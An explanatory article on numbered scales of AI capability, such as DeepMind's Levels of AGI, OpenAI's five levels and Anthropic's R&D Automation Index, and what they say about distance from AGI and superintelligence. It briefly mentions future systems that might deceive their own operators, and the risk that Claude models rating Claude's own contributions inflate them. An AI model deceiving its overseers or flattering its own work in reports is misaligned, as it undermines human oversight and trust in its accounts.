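# Numbered scales of AI capability with AGI and superintelligence as upper levels, and how far current systems are from them

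## What the numbered scales are and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, which are tasks done with the mind rather than the body, such as writing, calculating, planning, programming and learning a new skill. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that surpasses humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Both terms describe a degree of ability, not a particular machine or a way of building one. In the 2020s, researchers and AI companies began to measure progress toward AGI and ASI numerically, using levels from 1 to 5, percentages, scores in points or lengths of time. A level is a numbered step on such a scale with a stated condition for reaching it, and a placement is the assignment of a system to a level.

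*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, traces the term AGI to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, that the people who took up the term in those years expected machines to surpass human ability. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

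### Three steps, then degrees

Popular accounts usually divide AI into three levels, with AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as the upper two. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) gives the standard definitions. Artificial narrow intelligence performs a single function, such as playing chess, at human level or better. AGI can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can. ASI surpasses people in virtually all domains and can potentially set its own goals.

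This three-step division is a poor fit for the AI that people actually use. O'Neill and colleagues report that most experts still classify ChatGPT as narrow AI, alongside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, which seems strange for a program that can both draft a letter and debug code. But the ChatGPT of 2023 did not belong under AGI either, because it did too many things unreliably. The three steps combine generality, which is how wide a range of tasks a system can do, with performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people. Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) could address almost any subject but were barely articulate, so a single scale from narrow to super has no sensible place for both them and the calculator.

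Another problem with yes-or-no definitions of AGI is that people draw the line in different places. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced "Levels of AGI", reviews nine definitions. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set five tests, including competent cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a system without a robot body fails. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best chatbots of that year were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics and tasks. The GPT-4 of 2023 would count as AGI only under the last of these four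 definitions, even if everyone agreed on what it could do. Legg's milder definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, still doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

Morris and colleagues responded with a scale of several levels. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version of AGI at Level 1, Suleyman's at Level 2 and OpenAI's at about Level 4. They also had a practical reason for using several levels. They expect different risks at different levels, with large-scale job displacement arriving before systems that might deceive their own operators, and a definition with a single endpoint gives policymakers little to work with until that endpoint is close.

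People still debate whether AGI has arrived as a yes-or-no question. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that it had arrived, or nearly arrived, with its GPT-6 Astra model. Musser replied that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago, but that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told him that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first. Bach's condition concerns how a system acquires its ability. Morris and colleagues deliberately exclude such conditions, along with consciousness, because they want to grade only what a system can do.

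### The driving levels

This grading is modeled on the levels of driving automation that SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first published in January 2014. SAE took most of its levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added one more, full automation, at the top. SAE's current *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the system works only under set conditions.

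- Level 0, no driving automation: the driver does all the driving, even if the car can brake by itself in an emergency.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the system either steers or controls the speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2, partial automation: the system does both, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- Level 3, conditional automation: the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and a person must be ready to take over on request.
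- Level 4, high automation: the system also deals with its own failures, for instance by pulling over, so within its set conditions nobody has to stand ready.
- Level 5, full automation: the same, on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage.

These levels describe how driving is divided between person and machine, not how well the machine drives. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish the level from outside. A Level 5 car does not automatically drop to Level 4 if it meets one road it cannot handle. Similarly, a person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car still has the assigned role of being ready to take over.

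The driving levels do not officially form a ranking, which is surprising given how AI researchers later used them. SAE International calls the numbers "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they are labels and Level 4 is not supposed to be better or more sophisticated than Level 3. For example, airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks, while a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International also rules out fractions such as 2.5. People evidently use them anyway, since an interview about the revision in its magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), includes the statement that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus". But the interviewee also described the standard as a convention that could have been different.

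Morris and colleagues wanted a shared vocabulary of a few numbered steps that engineers and legislators could both cite. They kept the numbering from 0 to 5 but changed what it measures. Their main levels grade a system's performance against a reference population, in their case skilled adults, and a separate scale of autonomy covers who is in charge. This change turned the levels into ranks, so a Level 3 system on the DeepMind scale by definition performs better than a Level 2 system.

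Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based its 2023 AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels used for laboratories. The AI Safety Levels grade how dangerous a system is and what precautions it needs, so they measure risk more than capability.

### What "far from the top" can mean

Whether a system is far from the top of a scale depends on what kind of numbers the scale uses. The usual classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) distinguished four kinds of scale by how freely the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose. The loosest is the nominal scale, where numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. Any two players could swap numbers, and the difference between their numbers doesn't measure how far apart they are in any respect.

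An ordinal scale gives only an order. In a race, for example, the runner in third place finished behind the runner in second, but the gap could be a hundredth of a second or ten minutes. Any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original, so one could replace levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with their squares, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. A system at Level 2 would be "40% of the way up" on the first numbering and 16% on the second, so neither percentage is a meaningful measure of progress. One can count the levels that remain but not say how far apart they are.

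On an interval scale, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in what is being measured. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10 (in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50). Water at 20 degrees is 80 degrees short of boiling at sea level, a distance that is meaningful only because boiling has a known position on the scale.

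Metres form a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero. A runner 50 metres into a 100-metre race has covered half the distance, whatever unit is used to measure it.

The numbered levels of AI are ordinal, meaning that they rank systems but don't measure the distance between levels, even when they are defined by percentiles. DeepMind sets Levels 2, 3 and 4 at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A system going from Level 2 to Level 3 overtakes another 40 people in every hundred, and one going from Level 3 to Level 4 overtakes only nine more. The percentiles don't show how much more ability each step takes, or how many years of research.

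A ratio scale can also measure something other than capability. One popular measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in the working time of a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. This is a ratio scale because hours have a true zero and a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. O'Neill and colleagues start from a time horizon that doubles about every seven months and conclude that AI systems become more than three times "more capable" each year. Their arithmetic is right (12 months is about 1.7 doublings, a factor of roughly 3.3), but the tripling is in the length of the tasks. Nobody has shown that a system that manages tasks three times as long is three times as capable, or what that would mean. O'Neill and colleagues add that it remains to be seen whether the trend holds for real-world tasks.

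Psychologists have long faced this difficulty. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal and noticed that his colleagues calculated averages from them anyway. He didn't forbid this, because the results were often useful, but he advised care in drawing conclusions. Some statisticians think even his classification is too rigid, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore decades of criticism and newer methods of data analysis. For AI scales, claiming that a system is halfway to the top requires first showing that the steps are equal.

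### The families of scale

The scales in use fall into four families. Grids sort systems by both performance and generality, and the DeepMind levels are the main example. Ladders define each step by the work a system can do, like the five levels that OpenAI drew up in 2024. Percentage scores divide human mental ability into parts and measure a system on each one, as the AGI Score of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues does. Burnell and colleagues propose a similar profile of ten faculties, such as memory and reasoning, but without a single total. Continuous indices rise with capability and have no steps. They include the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and the time horizon of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

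| Family | Scale | Author and year | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of performance and generality | Levels of AGI | Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Level 5: ASI |
| Ladder of work done | Five levels | OpenAI, 2024 | Level 5: AI that can do the work of an organisation |
| Percentage score | AGI Score | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | 100%: AGI |
| Percentile profile | Ten cognitive faculties | Burnell and colleagues, 2026 | 99th percentile of the human sample on all ten |
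| Continuous index | ECI | Epoch AI, 2025 | None |
| Continuous index | Time horizon | METR, 2025 | None |

### Two distances

How far current systems are from the top depends on the scale, as the last column of the table shows. The top is ASI on the DeepMind grid and AGI on the AGI Score, while the two continuous indices have no top. AGI and ASI are different distances from current systems, though people often ask about them together.

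The DeepMind grid includes both AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI). Morris and colleagues think most earlier definitions of AGI fit best at Level 2, "Competent", which requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. ASI is Level 5, where the system outperforms every human. They placed the leading chatbots of September 2023 at Level 1, one level below AGI as usually defined and four below ASI.

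The two distances also call for different evidence. A task that most people manage and a system cannot do counts against AGI. To show that a system is not an ASI, it is enough that the best human specialists still beat it in a good many fields, and that could be true of a system that outdoes nearly everyone else. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do on his own, only faster. That is a sound reason to deny that Astra is superintelligent. As a reason to deny that it is an AGI it is very weak, since keeping up with a capable human is roughly what the term asks for. (He also finds that Astra lacks a creative spark, and that complaint does bear on AGI.)

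Agüera y Arcas thinks many people now confuse the two terms, using "AGI" for what he would call ASI. A system that falls short of AGI also falls short of ASI, but a system that falls short of ASI may still have reached AGI.

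## DeepMind's grid of performance and generality

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the DeepMind grid in *Levels of AGI* in November 2023, hoping it would be useful in the same way as the driving levels. They left that hope out of the abstract when they published the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024, and they revised the paper again in September 2025. The revised version still has no test for placing a system on the grid, so placement remains a matter of judgment.

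### Six principles

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from nine earlier definitions of AGI. The grid's columns and rows come from principles 2 and 6, and the other four principles are about what a test should count.

1. Focus on capabilities, not processes. This keeps consciousness out of the levels, partly for a practical reason: scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both, is not much help either. It often shows how easy people are to fool, and modern language models pass some versions of it.
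2. Focus on generality and performance. This is why the grid has two dimensions.
3. Focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones. A system doesn't need a robot body to count as general. It does need metacognition, meaning the skills of managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask for help.
4. Focus on potential, not deployment. A system earns its level by showing that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. If the law kept a capable system out of hospitals, for instance, its level would stay the same.
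5. Focus on ecological validity, which means that test tasks should resemble things people do and value in real life. The value can be social or artistic as well as economic. Testers may therefore have to give up some tests that are popular mainly because a computer can score them.
6. Focus on the path to AGI, not a single endpoint. This is why there are several levels, each of which should eventually have its own tests.

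### The levels and their examples

The grid's rows are levels of performance, and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. Morris and colleagues fill it in as follows, with the general column as of 2023.

| Level | Condition | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
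| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson, PaLI, detectors of toxic comments, leading language models on some tasks | Not yet achieved |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
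| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | ASI, not yet achieved |

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small jobs for pay, so it can handle almost any task, but people supply the intelligence. SHRDLU was an early 1970s program that moved blocks around a simulated table in response to typed commands. PaLI answers questions about pictures, Watson is IBM's question-answering system, and Imagen and DALL-E 2 generate images. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at this one task. The other systems at Levels 4 and 5 play board games.

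Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) renamed it "Exceptional" because they thought that described the capability better. Morris and colleagues adopted the new name in their 2025 revision and kept the threshold at the 99th percentile. Shah and colleagues wanted the level for DeepMind's safety plan, to give a concrete picture of the kind of system the precautions have to deal with. They say that no single level marks the point where the various risks appear. This is a sensible use of the grid, and it works even if nobody can say which level today's systems have reached.

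The percentiles from Level 2 upward refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, the comparison is with people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the levels harder to reach than if the comparison were with all adults. Of 100 adults picked at random, probably none knows both Finnish and Japanese, so a system could outperform 99 of them at translating Finnish into Japanese and still translate badly. To be Competent at this task, the system would have to match the median person who knows both languages. Level 1 uses an unskilled human as its standard, so the reference population changes between Level 1 and Level 2 as well as from task to task.

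*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is an ill-defined standard of comparison, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. The percentiles are a reasonable partial answer, since they specify a group of people and a position within it. They don't address the paper's two further objections, that researchers have no standard set of tasks and no agreed way of combining different abilities.

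Morris and colleagues don't always stick to their own reference population. They place DALL-E 2 at Level 3 because its pictures are better than most people could draw, and keep it out of Level 4 because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. But Level 3 requires outperforming at least 90% of people who can draw, and drawing better than most people in general doesn't establish that. Level 3 may still have been the right placement.

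The same example exposes a conflict between two of the principles. Morris and colleagues think DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the requests that produce its best results. Skilled users were even selling their requests. The researchers conclude that a good benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, should approximate performance in actual use. Yet under Principle 4, potential is what counts. The same image generator would be at Level 3 with an expert typing the requests and at Level 2 with an ordinary user, and the principles don't specify which of them should write the requests for the test.

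### The rule for general systems

In the general column, each level is the minimum performance a system must reach on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most of them, but it could be Expert or even Superhuman at some.

Morris and colleagues placed the leading chatbots of September 2023 at Level 1, Emerging, because they judged that to be the chatbots' level at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. They rated ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 as Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming. They did not use a list of tasks or a count, and they describe the entries in their grid as approximate.

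The placement is also old. The 2025 revision keeps the judgment from September 2023, including "not yet achieved" next to Competent AGI, so the label does not show whether systems from 2025 or 2026 have reached that level.

The two columns have also caused some confusion. Language models appear twice in the grid, as Emerging AGI and as Competent Narrow AI for the few tasks they did well in 2023. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) includes only the narrow entry, and gives their placement as "Competent" narrow AI "rather than any level of genuine AGI". This is wrong, since Emerging AGI is a level of AGI on this scale, but the mistake is easy to make when one system appears in two cells.

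Morris and colleagues recommend that developers describe the whole mixture of levels in each model's documentation. This would be more informative than the overall level, because two Level 1 systems can be good at different things. The difference could matter for safety, and they give the example of a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before it does in ethical reasoning.

### How many tasks are "most"?

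The grid can't place a general system until someone decides what share of tasks counts as "most". Morris and colleagues leave this open, and their remarks suggest different answers. They say that a system that passes the majority of a future benchmark at some level can be assumed to have that level for practical purposes. But they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since individual people have uneven abilities too and still count as generally intelligent. They hesitate to set a specific rule, such as 90%. They also say that showing a system is not an AGI at a given level only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately, which suggests that a handful of failures would be enough.

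These standards can give very different results for the same system. A hypothetical system tested on ten tasks might score at these percentiles among skilled adults: 99, 96, 95, 93, 92, 91, 60, 55, 40 and 15. The 40 is for planning a long project, and the 15 is for learning an unfamiliar game. Six of the ten results are at or above the 90th percentile, and eight are at or above the 50th.

| Share of tasks required | Tasks needed | Tasks at the 90th percentile or above | Tasks at the 50th percentile or above | Resulting level |
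|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 6 | 6 | 8 | 3, Expert |
| 80% | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2, Competent |
| 90% | 9 | 6 | 8 | 1, Emerging |

With a simple majority, six tasks are enough, so the system is an Expert AGI (Level 3). If the rule requires 80%, the system misses Level 3 by two tasks but just reaches Level 2. If the rule requires 90%, it misses Level 2 by one task and drops to Level 1, assuming that someone at the 40th percentile of skilled project planners is at least as good as an unskilled person. The required percentage therefore determines whether the same system reaches Level 2, which Morris and colleagues regard as the closest match for most definitions of AGI.

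In effect, the level depends on a single result: the sixth-best (91) under the majority rule, the eighth-best (55) under the 80% rule, and the ninth-best (40) under the 90% rule. A system can therefore improve a lot without changing level. Under the 90% rule, this one could rise to the 99th percentile on its eight best tasks and still be at Level 1. Improving project planning alone from 40 to 50 would take it to Level 2.

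Of these options, requiring a high share of tasks seems closer to what people mean by "general". If a simple majority were enough, an Expert AGI could do four tasks in ten no better than a beginner. With a high share, though, the level mostly reflects what a system is bad at, so readers also need the full list of results to learn what it is good at.

### Who chooses the tasks

A real test needs someone to choose the tasks, which the example took as given. Morris and colleagues decline to do this because they think the job is too complex and needs people from many organizations and disciplines. (Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties are a later DeepMind attempt at part of it.) Morris and colleagues do say that a suitable benchmark would cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning new skills and creativity. Some of the tasks would be open-ended or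 interactive, and people might have to judge the results. They expect such tasks to be harder to score than the usual tests but closer to real life.

Psychological tests of human intelligence are another possible source. Morris and colleagues want researchers to check these tests before using them, since a test that measures something meaningful in people may not measure the same thing in a computer.

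The choice of tasks can change a system's level even when everyone agrees on the required share. Suppose the testers split the game-learning task into card games, board games and video games, and the invented system is at the 15th percentile on each. It is still at the 90th percentile on six tasks, but there are now twelve in total, so six is no longer a majority. Under the majority rule, the system falls from Level 3 to Level 2, even though its abilities haven't changed.

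Testing can also be biased in the system's favor. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), claims that AI is "better than average" are unstable because people choose the supporting tasks after building the systems, when they already know what the systems do well. Morris and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks, because no fixed list could include everything a general system might do. If a system keeps passing tasks that its developers had never seen, its remaining failures are probably too unusual to matter much in practice.

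This is a good safeguard, but it means that a system's level can go down. A system that reached Level 2 in the spring might fail tasks that testers added in the autumn, so each placement would need a date and a benchmark version.

### Compulsory tasks and tools

Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality. They single out three: learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and understanding what other people think and know. But they leave open whether a system must pass any particular task to earn a level.

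There is a strong argument for making the ability to learn compulsory. Developers can't prepare a system in advance for every possible use, so a system that can't learn will eventually meet a task it can't do. Knowing when to ask for help is also important, because people can't safely hand over work to a system that doesn't recognize when a task is beyond its ability. To do this, the system has to predict how likely it is to succeed.

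A compulsory task can easily outweigh all the others. The invented system's worst result is for learning an unfamiliar game, at the 15th percentile. If learning were compulsory, the system could not get past Level 1 under any of the three rules, despite its six results above the 90th percentile. The grid provides no basis for choosing between those who would find this correct, because they think learning is the core of general intelligence, and those who would find it absurd, because they care about how much useful work the system can do.

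The last open question is whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI-based ones. Morris and colleagues think the answer may depend on the task. For example, a test of whether a self-driving car is safe enough would not be very informative if it compared the car with a driver who lacks modern safety aids, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them.

This is reasonable for cars, but it means the standard changes over time. If skilled adults may use a chatbot, the 50th percentile rises every time chatbots improve. If the system under test is a chatbot they may use, they can copy its answers and tie with it. If they may not use any chatbot, the system is compared with a way of working that many of them have already given up. Either rule is defensible, but results under one are weak evidence of levels under the other.

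### Degrees of generality

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes in degrees and that the grid's two columns treat it as either present or absent. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind.) They want to help policymakers regulate AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with limited supervision, and they think forecasting an agent's effects requires knowing how general it is. They propose replacing the two columns with a scale that has a zero level and five degrees of generality above it.

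- G.0, null value: the system has no ability in any domain.
- G.1, single speciality: it masters one task, such as one game, and can't transfer this ability even to closely related tasks.
- G.2, task domain mastery: it masters a closely related set of tasks, such as board games.
- G.3, multiple task domain mastery: it works successfully in domains that call for different abilities, for example language, logic and creativity.
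- G.4, majority task domain mastery: it works successfully in most domains of human thought.
- G.5, fully general: it can do all human cognitive tasks in all domains.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are right that the DeepMind grid groups too many different systems in its narrow column. The column includes both a detector that only flags toxic comments and Siri, which can set an alarm, look up the weather and send a message. On their new scale, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, because driving involves a set of related tasks. The DeepMind grid cannot show this real difference.

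But the new scale doesn't separate systems well at the general end, where the disputes about AGI are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at G.3, even though they rate Claude higher on the three other qualities they grade (autonomy, the ability to affect its surroundings, and the complexity of its goals). The next level, G.4, requires a majority of domains, and the one after that requires every task in every domain, so a system could keep gaining abilities and stay at G.4 for a very long time.

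The degrees of generality also bring back the problems they were meant to avoid. G.4 refers to a majority of domains, which nobody can count without first listing the domains. Words like "master" and "work successfully" describe performance without giving a percentile, so it is hard to know how good a system has to be. ChatGPT-3.5 was far from mastering everything it could talk about. The DeepMind grid rates performance and generality separately, so it can show that a system is both general and mediocre, as the chatbots of 2023 were.

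Performance and generality are easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes both schemes as five gradations of generality, but the levels of Morris and colleagues are gradations of performance. Morris and colleagues invite the confusion by also writing about systems reaching a "level of generality".

Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, also changed the grid, adding a third column, "Broad", between narrow and general for systems that combine expert skill in some areas with basic ability everywhere else. At the column's first stage, a system beats 90% of skilled adults in one domain and is at least as good as an unskilled person in general. The second stage requires expertise in about 20% of everyday tasks, and the third in about 90% of all tasks. They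 thought the medical language models of 2024 were close to the first stage.

Percentages are an improvement on "most", but the 20% has a weak basis. Zhang and colleagues take it from the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that a fifth of the causes produce four fifths of the effects. They infer, without testing it, that a fifth of all skills would cover nearly 80% of ordinary situations. Their third stage, a system at the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks, would be an Expert AGI under any of the three rules in the ten-task example. They place it a stage below Expert AGI, so two readings of the DeepMind grid can differ widely.

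A simpler repair would be to drop the columns and report the share of tasks on which a system reaches each performance threshold. This follows from Morris and colleagues' own definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given threshold. Generality in that sense is a matter of degree, although the columns make it look like a yes-or-no matter. The invented system would score 80% at the Competent level, 60% at Expert and 10% at Exceptional. Testers would still need to agree on a list of tasks, but not on how many tasks count as "most".

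## Ladders defined by the work a system does

Some scales define each level by a kind of work, such as holding a conversation or running an organization, rather than by percentiles. These levels are easy to picture and don't require recruiting a sample of skilled adults for comparison. But someone still has to decide how well a system must do the work, for how long and with how much help.

### OpenAI's five levels

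OpenAI's leaders presented five levels to their staff at a meeting on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported them two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists them from a company document that Bloomberg reproduced:

- Level 1, Chatbots: AI that can converse in ordinary language.
- Level 2, Reasoners: AI that solves problems at a human level.
- Level 3, Agents: systems that can take actions.
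- Level 4, Innovators: AI that can "aid in invention".
- Level 5, Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

The leaders placed their systems at Level 1 but "on the cusp" of Level 2. According to The Decoder, they also showed staff a model based on GPT-4 that reportedly came closer to human reasoning. The placement dates from the time of GPT-4o, and none of the reports mentions a test behind it.

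Level 2 has the most detailed definition. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, reports that a Level 2 system does "basic problem-solving tasks" as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. This is hard to apply because many people without a doctorate are just as good at basic problems. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was predicting PhD-level AI in about a year and a half. If that was the standard for Level 2, the level was further away than OpenAI's claim to be on the cusp of it suggested.

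The higher levels don't specify a success rate, time limit or list of tasks, so "taking actions" could describe both a program that books a meeting and a thermostat. The difficulty of Level 4 also depends greatly on its wording. A search engine can aid in invention, but The Decoder's summary of the level requires AI to make new inventions, which most people never do.

The list doesn't mention AGI either. The Decoder equates Level 5 with the AGI of OpenAI's charter, while Goldman asks whether AGI might be Level 4, Level 5 or some future Level 6, and where ASI would go. She points out that OpenAI had a commercial interest in the answer. Under the company's structure at the time, its board decided when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft's license did not cover any system past that point. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had more or less arrived, but because its list doesn't assign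 AGI a level, the claim can't be matched to one.

### Why the order is not guaranteed

Systems don't have to reach the levels in order, though the numbering suggests they will. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, meets the condition for Level 4 because it can help chemists invent a drug, even though it can't hold a conversation, which Level 1 requires.

OpenAI presumably had general systems in mind, but those may not reach the levels in order either. Suppose Level 3 requires a system to act reliably for several days, which seems a reasonable standard for an agent that people can leave alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, about two working days for a skilled person. However, that is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and a 50% success rate isn't reliable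 enough for Level 3.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in November 2026 that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to measure. In the same statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he reported METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AI therefore meets the weaker reading of Level 4, "aid in invention", but not the stricter one, and it met the weaker reading before it had clearly reached Level 3.

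Level 5 is also hard to place in the order. Many organizations, such as taxi firms and grocery stores, run well without employing anyone with a PhD, so a system could do such an organization's work without being a Reasoner in OpenAI's sense or inventing anything.

Another objection is that the upper levels describe superintelligence but call it human-level AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allows for several routes to superintelligence, including higher speed and large numbers of smaller minds working together. A Level 5 system could well have both, since it might consist of thousands of copies of a model, each working faster than any employee. Even a Reasoner that answers questions only as well as someone with a PhD would probably do so in a fraction of the time.

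This objection holds for the most demanding readings of Level 5. A system that does all the work of a large research laboratory is far beyond any individual human, but one that does all the work of a grocery store may be no more capable than a team of competent workers. OpenAI's wording covers both, so the top of its ladder could be anywhere from ordinary human ability to something close to ASI.

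### Levels of autonomy

Axios said that neither OpenAI's levels nor DeepMind's mention that AI might act without human direction. This is true of DeepMind's performance levels, but Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate six-level scale that describes how people use a system.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has a similar scale for how far AI automates a single task in AI research and development (R&D). Anthropic later adopted this scale for its R&D Automation Index, where the levels are called AL0 to AL5.

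| Level | Autonomy (Morris and colleagues) | Automation of a task (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI: a person does everything | Not used: AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Tool: a person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Marginal: AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up, but the work stays the same |
| 2 | Consultant: AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Assists: AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person does most of the steering and reviews everything |
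| 3 | Collaborator: a person and AI work together as equals | Collaborates: AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4 | Expert: AI drives the work, and a person gives guidance or does subtasks | Leads: AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Agent: AI works fully autonomously | Autonomous: AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

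Level numbers can't be compared across ladders. OpenAI puts agents at Level 3, while Morris and colleagues put them at Level 5 and use "agent" only for a system that works on its own.

The autonomy levels also describe how a system is used, not the system itself. The same chatbot is a Tool when it corrects someone's commas and a Consultant when it summarizes a report for them. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. A hospital might keep a very accurate diagnostic system as a Consultant because it wants a doctor to make every decision. The autonomy level at which a system is used therefore doesn't show how capable it is or how far it is from AGI.

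### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Epoch AI designed its scale to estimate how close AI is to doing AI research by itself. Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks, but those tasks are too vague for this purpose. For example, one task for computer researchers is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI therefore listed more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Its researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 by their own judgment, and they call the ratings "quite subjective".

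Anthropic applied the same levels to its own work in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the index as one of three measurements, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had done, based on internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents.

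According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work that Claude led (AL4) rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Therefore, over 64% was at AL3, where Claude does large parts under close direction, and less than 10% was at lower levels.

Because so much of the work is at AL3, the 26% figure depends heavily on where a rater draws the line between "collaborates" and "leads". The rater has to judge whether a person closely directs the work or only supervises it, which may not be obvious from a Slack conversation. If a slightly more generous rater moved one in ten of the AL3 items up to AL4, the share of work that Claude leads would rise from 26% to about 32%.

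Another problem is that Claude models judged how much Claude had contributed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A constant bias can't easily explain the whole rise, since it would have inflated the February figure too. But some of the rise could come from a change in the records, because the raters would have found more evidence of Claude leading if staff wrote more about Claude's work in August or if agents wrote more of the records themselves.

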